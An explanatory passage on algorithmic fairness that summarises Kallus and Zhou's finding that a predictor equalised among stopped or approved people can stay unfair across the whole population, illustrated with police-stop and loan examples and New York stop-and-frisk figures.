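*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that a predictor made fair on the people stopped can be unfair in the whole population. In an invented example, 10% of innocent people in each group look suspicious. Police stop white people mainly when they look suspicious, so half of the innocent white people they stop look suspicious. They are less selective with Black people, so only 20% of the innocent Black people they stop look suspicious.

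| Innocent people whom the rule targets | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Target everyone who looks suspicious, among people stopped | 50% | 20% |
| The same rule, in the whole city | 10% | 10% |
| Adjusted rule, among people stopped | 20% | 20% |
| Adjusted rule, in the whole city | 4% | 10% |

The original rule treats innocent Black and white people equally in the city, but it appears unfair to white people in the police records. The adjusted rule equalises the recorded rates at 20% by targeting only two fifths of the white people who look suspicious. This makes innocent Black people two and a half times as likely as innocent white people to be targeted.

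Kallus and Zhou derive a general condition for this result. For each group, let Δ be the share of innocent people whom a rule clears in the whole population, minus the share it clears among people stopped. If the rule clears innocent people equally often among those stopped, then

gap in the population = Δ for white people − Δ for Black people.

In the example, the adjusted rule clears 80% of innocent people in each group among those stopped. In the city, it clears 96% of innocent white people and 90% of innocent Black people. These are increases of 16 and 10 points, which leave a gap of 6 points. Black people remain disadvantaged if Δ is larger for white people throughout the range that contains both groups' cut-offs. This happens when police require more suspicion before they stop a white person. If Δ is the same for both groups, no gap remains.

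The same can happen wherever a past decision determines whose outcomes are known. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou equalised true positive rates among people whose loans a lender had approved. At every equalised rate from 58% to 95%, the resulting rule still disadvantaged the same group among all applicants.

Kallus and Zhou assume that the decision to stop someone depends only on recorded features. The full set of features then satisfies Singh and colleagues' accuracy assumption, because people with the same features are equally likely to be innocent whether or not police stop them. But the fairness assumption fails, because the mix of features among innocent people whom police stop differs from the mix among innocent people in general. A developer who knows how common each combination of features is in the population can correct for this with the same kind of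 weights as in the flu example.

Kallus and Zhou trained a model on New York police stops for suspected weapon possession. They adjusted it to target innocent people equally often in five racial groups, then used census data on the racial composition of each police precinct to estimate how it would perform in the city. The table shows the share of innocent people the model would target.

| | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
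|---|---|---|
| Every group, among people stopped | 11% | 14% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% |

Under both definitions, innocent white people fared best. The model was also more likely to miss a weapon when the person carrying it was white. With equalized odds, it would miss 22% of white people with weapons, compared with 12% to 18% in the other groups.

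The census does not record whether residents have a suspicious bulge in their clothing or act furtively. For these estimates, Kallus and Zhou therefore made the strong assumption that a precinct's residents of each race resemble the people of that race whom police stopped there. The city figures account for where police made stops, but not for how selective officers were within a precinct. If officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence, as in the invented example, the true disparity could be larger. If officers relied on signs of a weapon that nobody recorded, the reweighted error rates could be wrong for every group.
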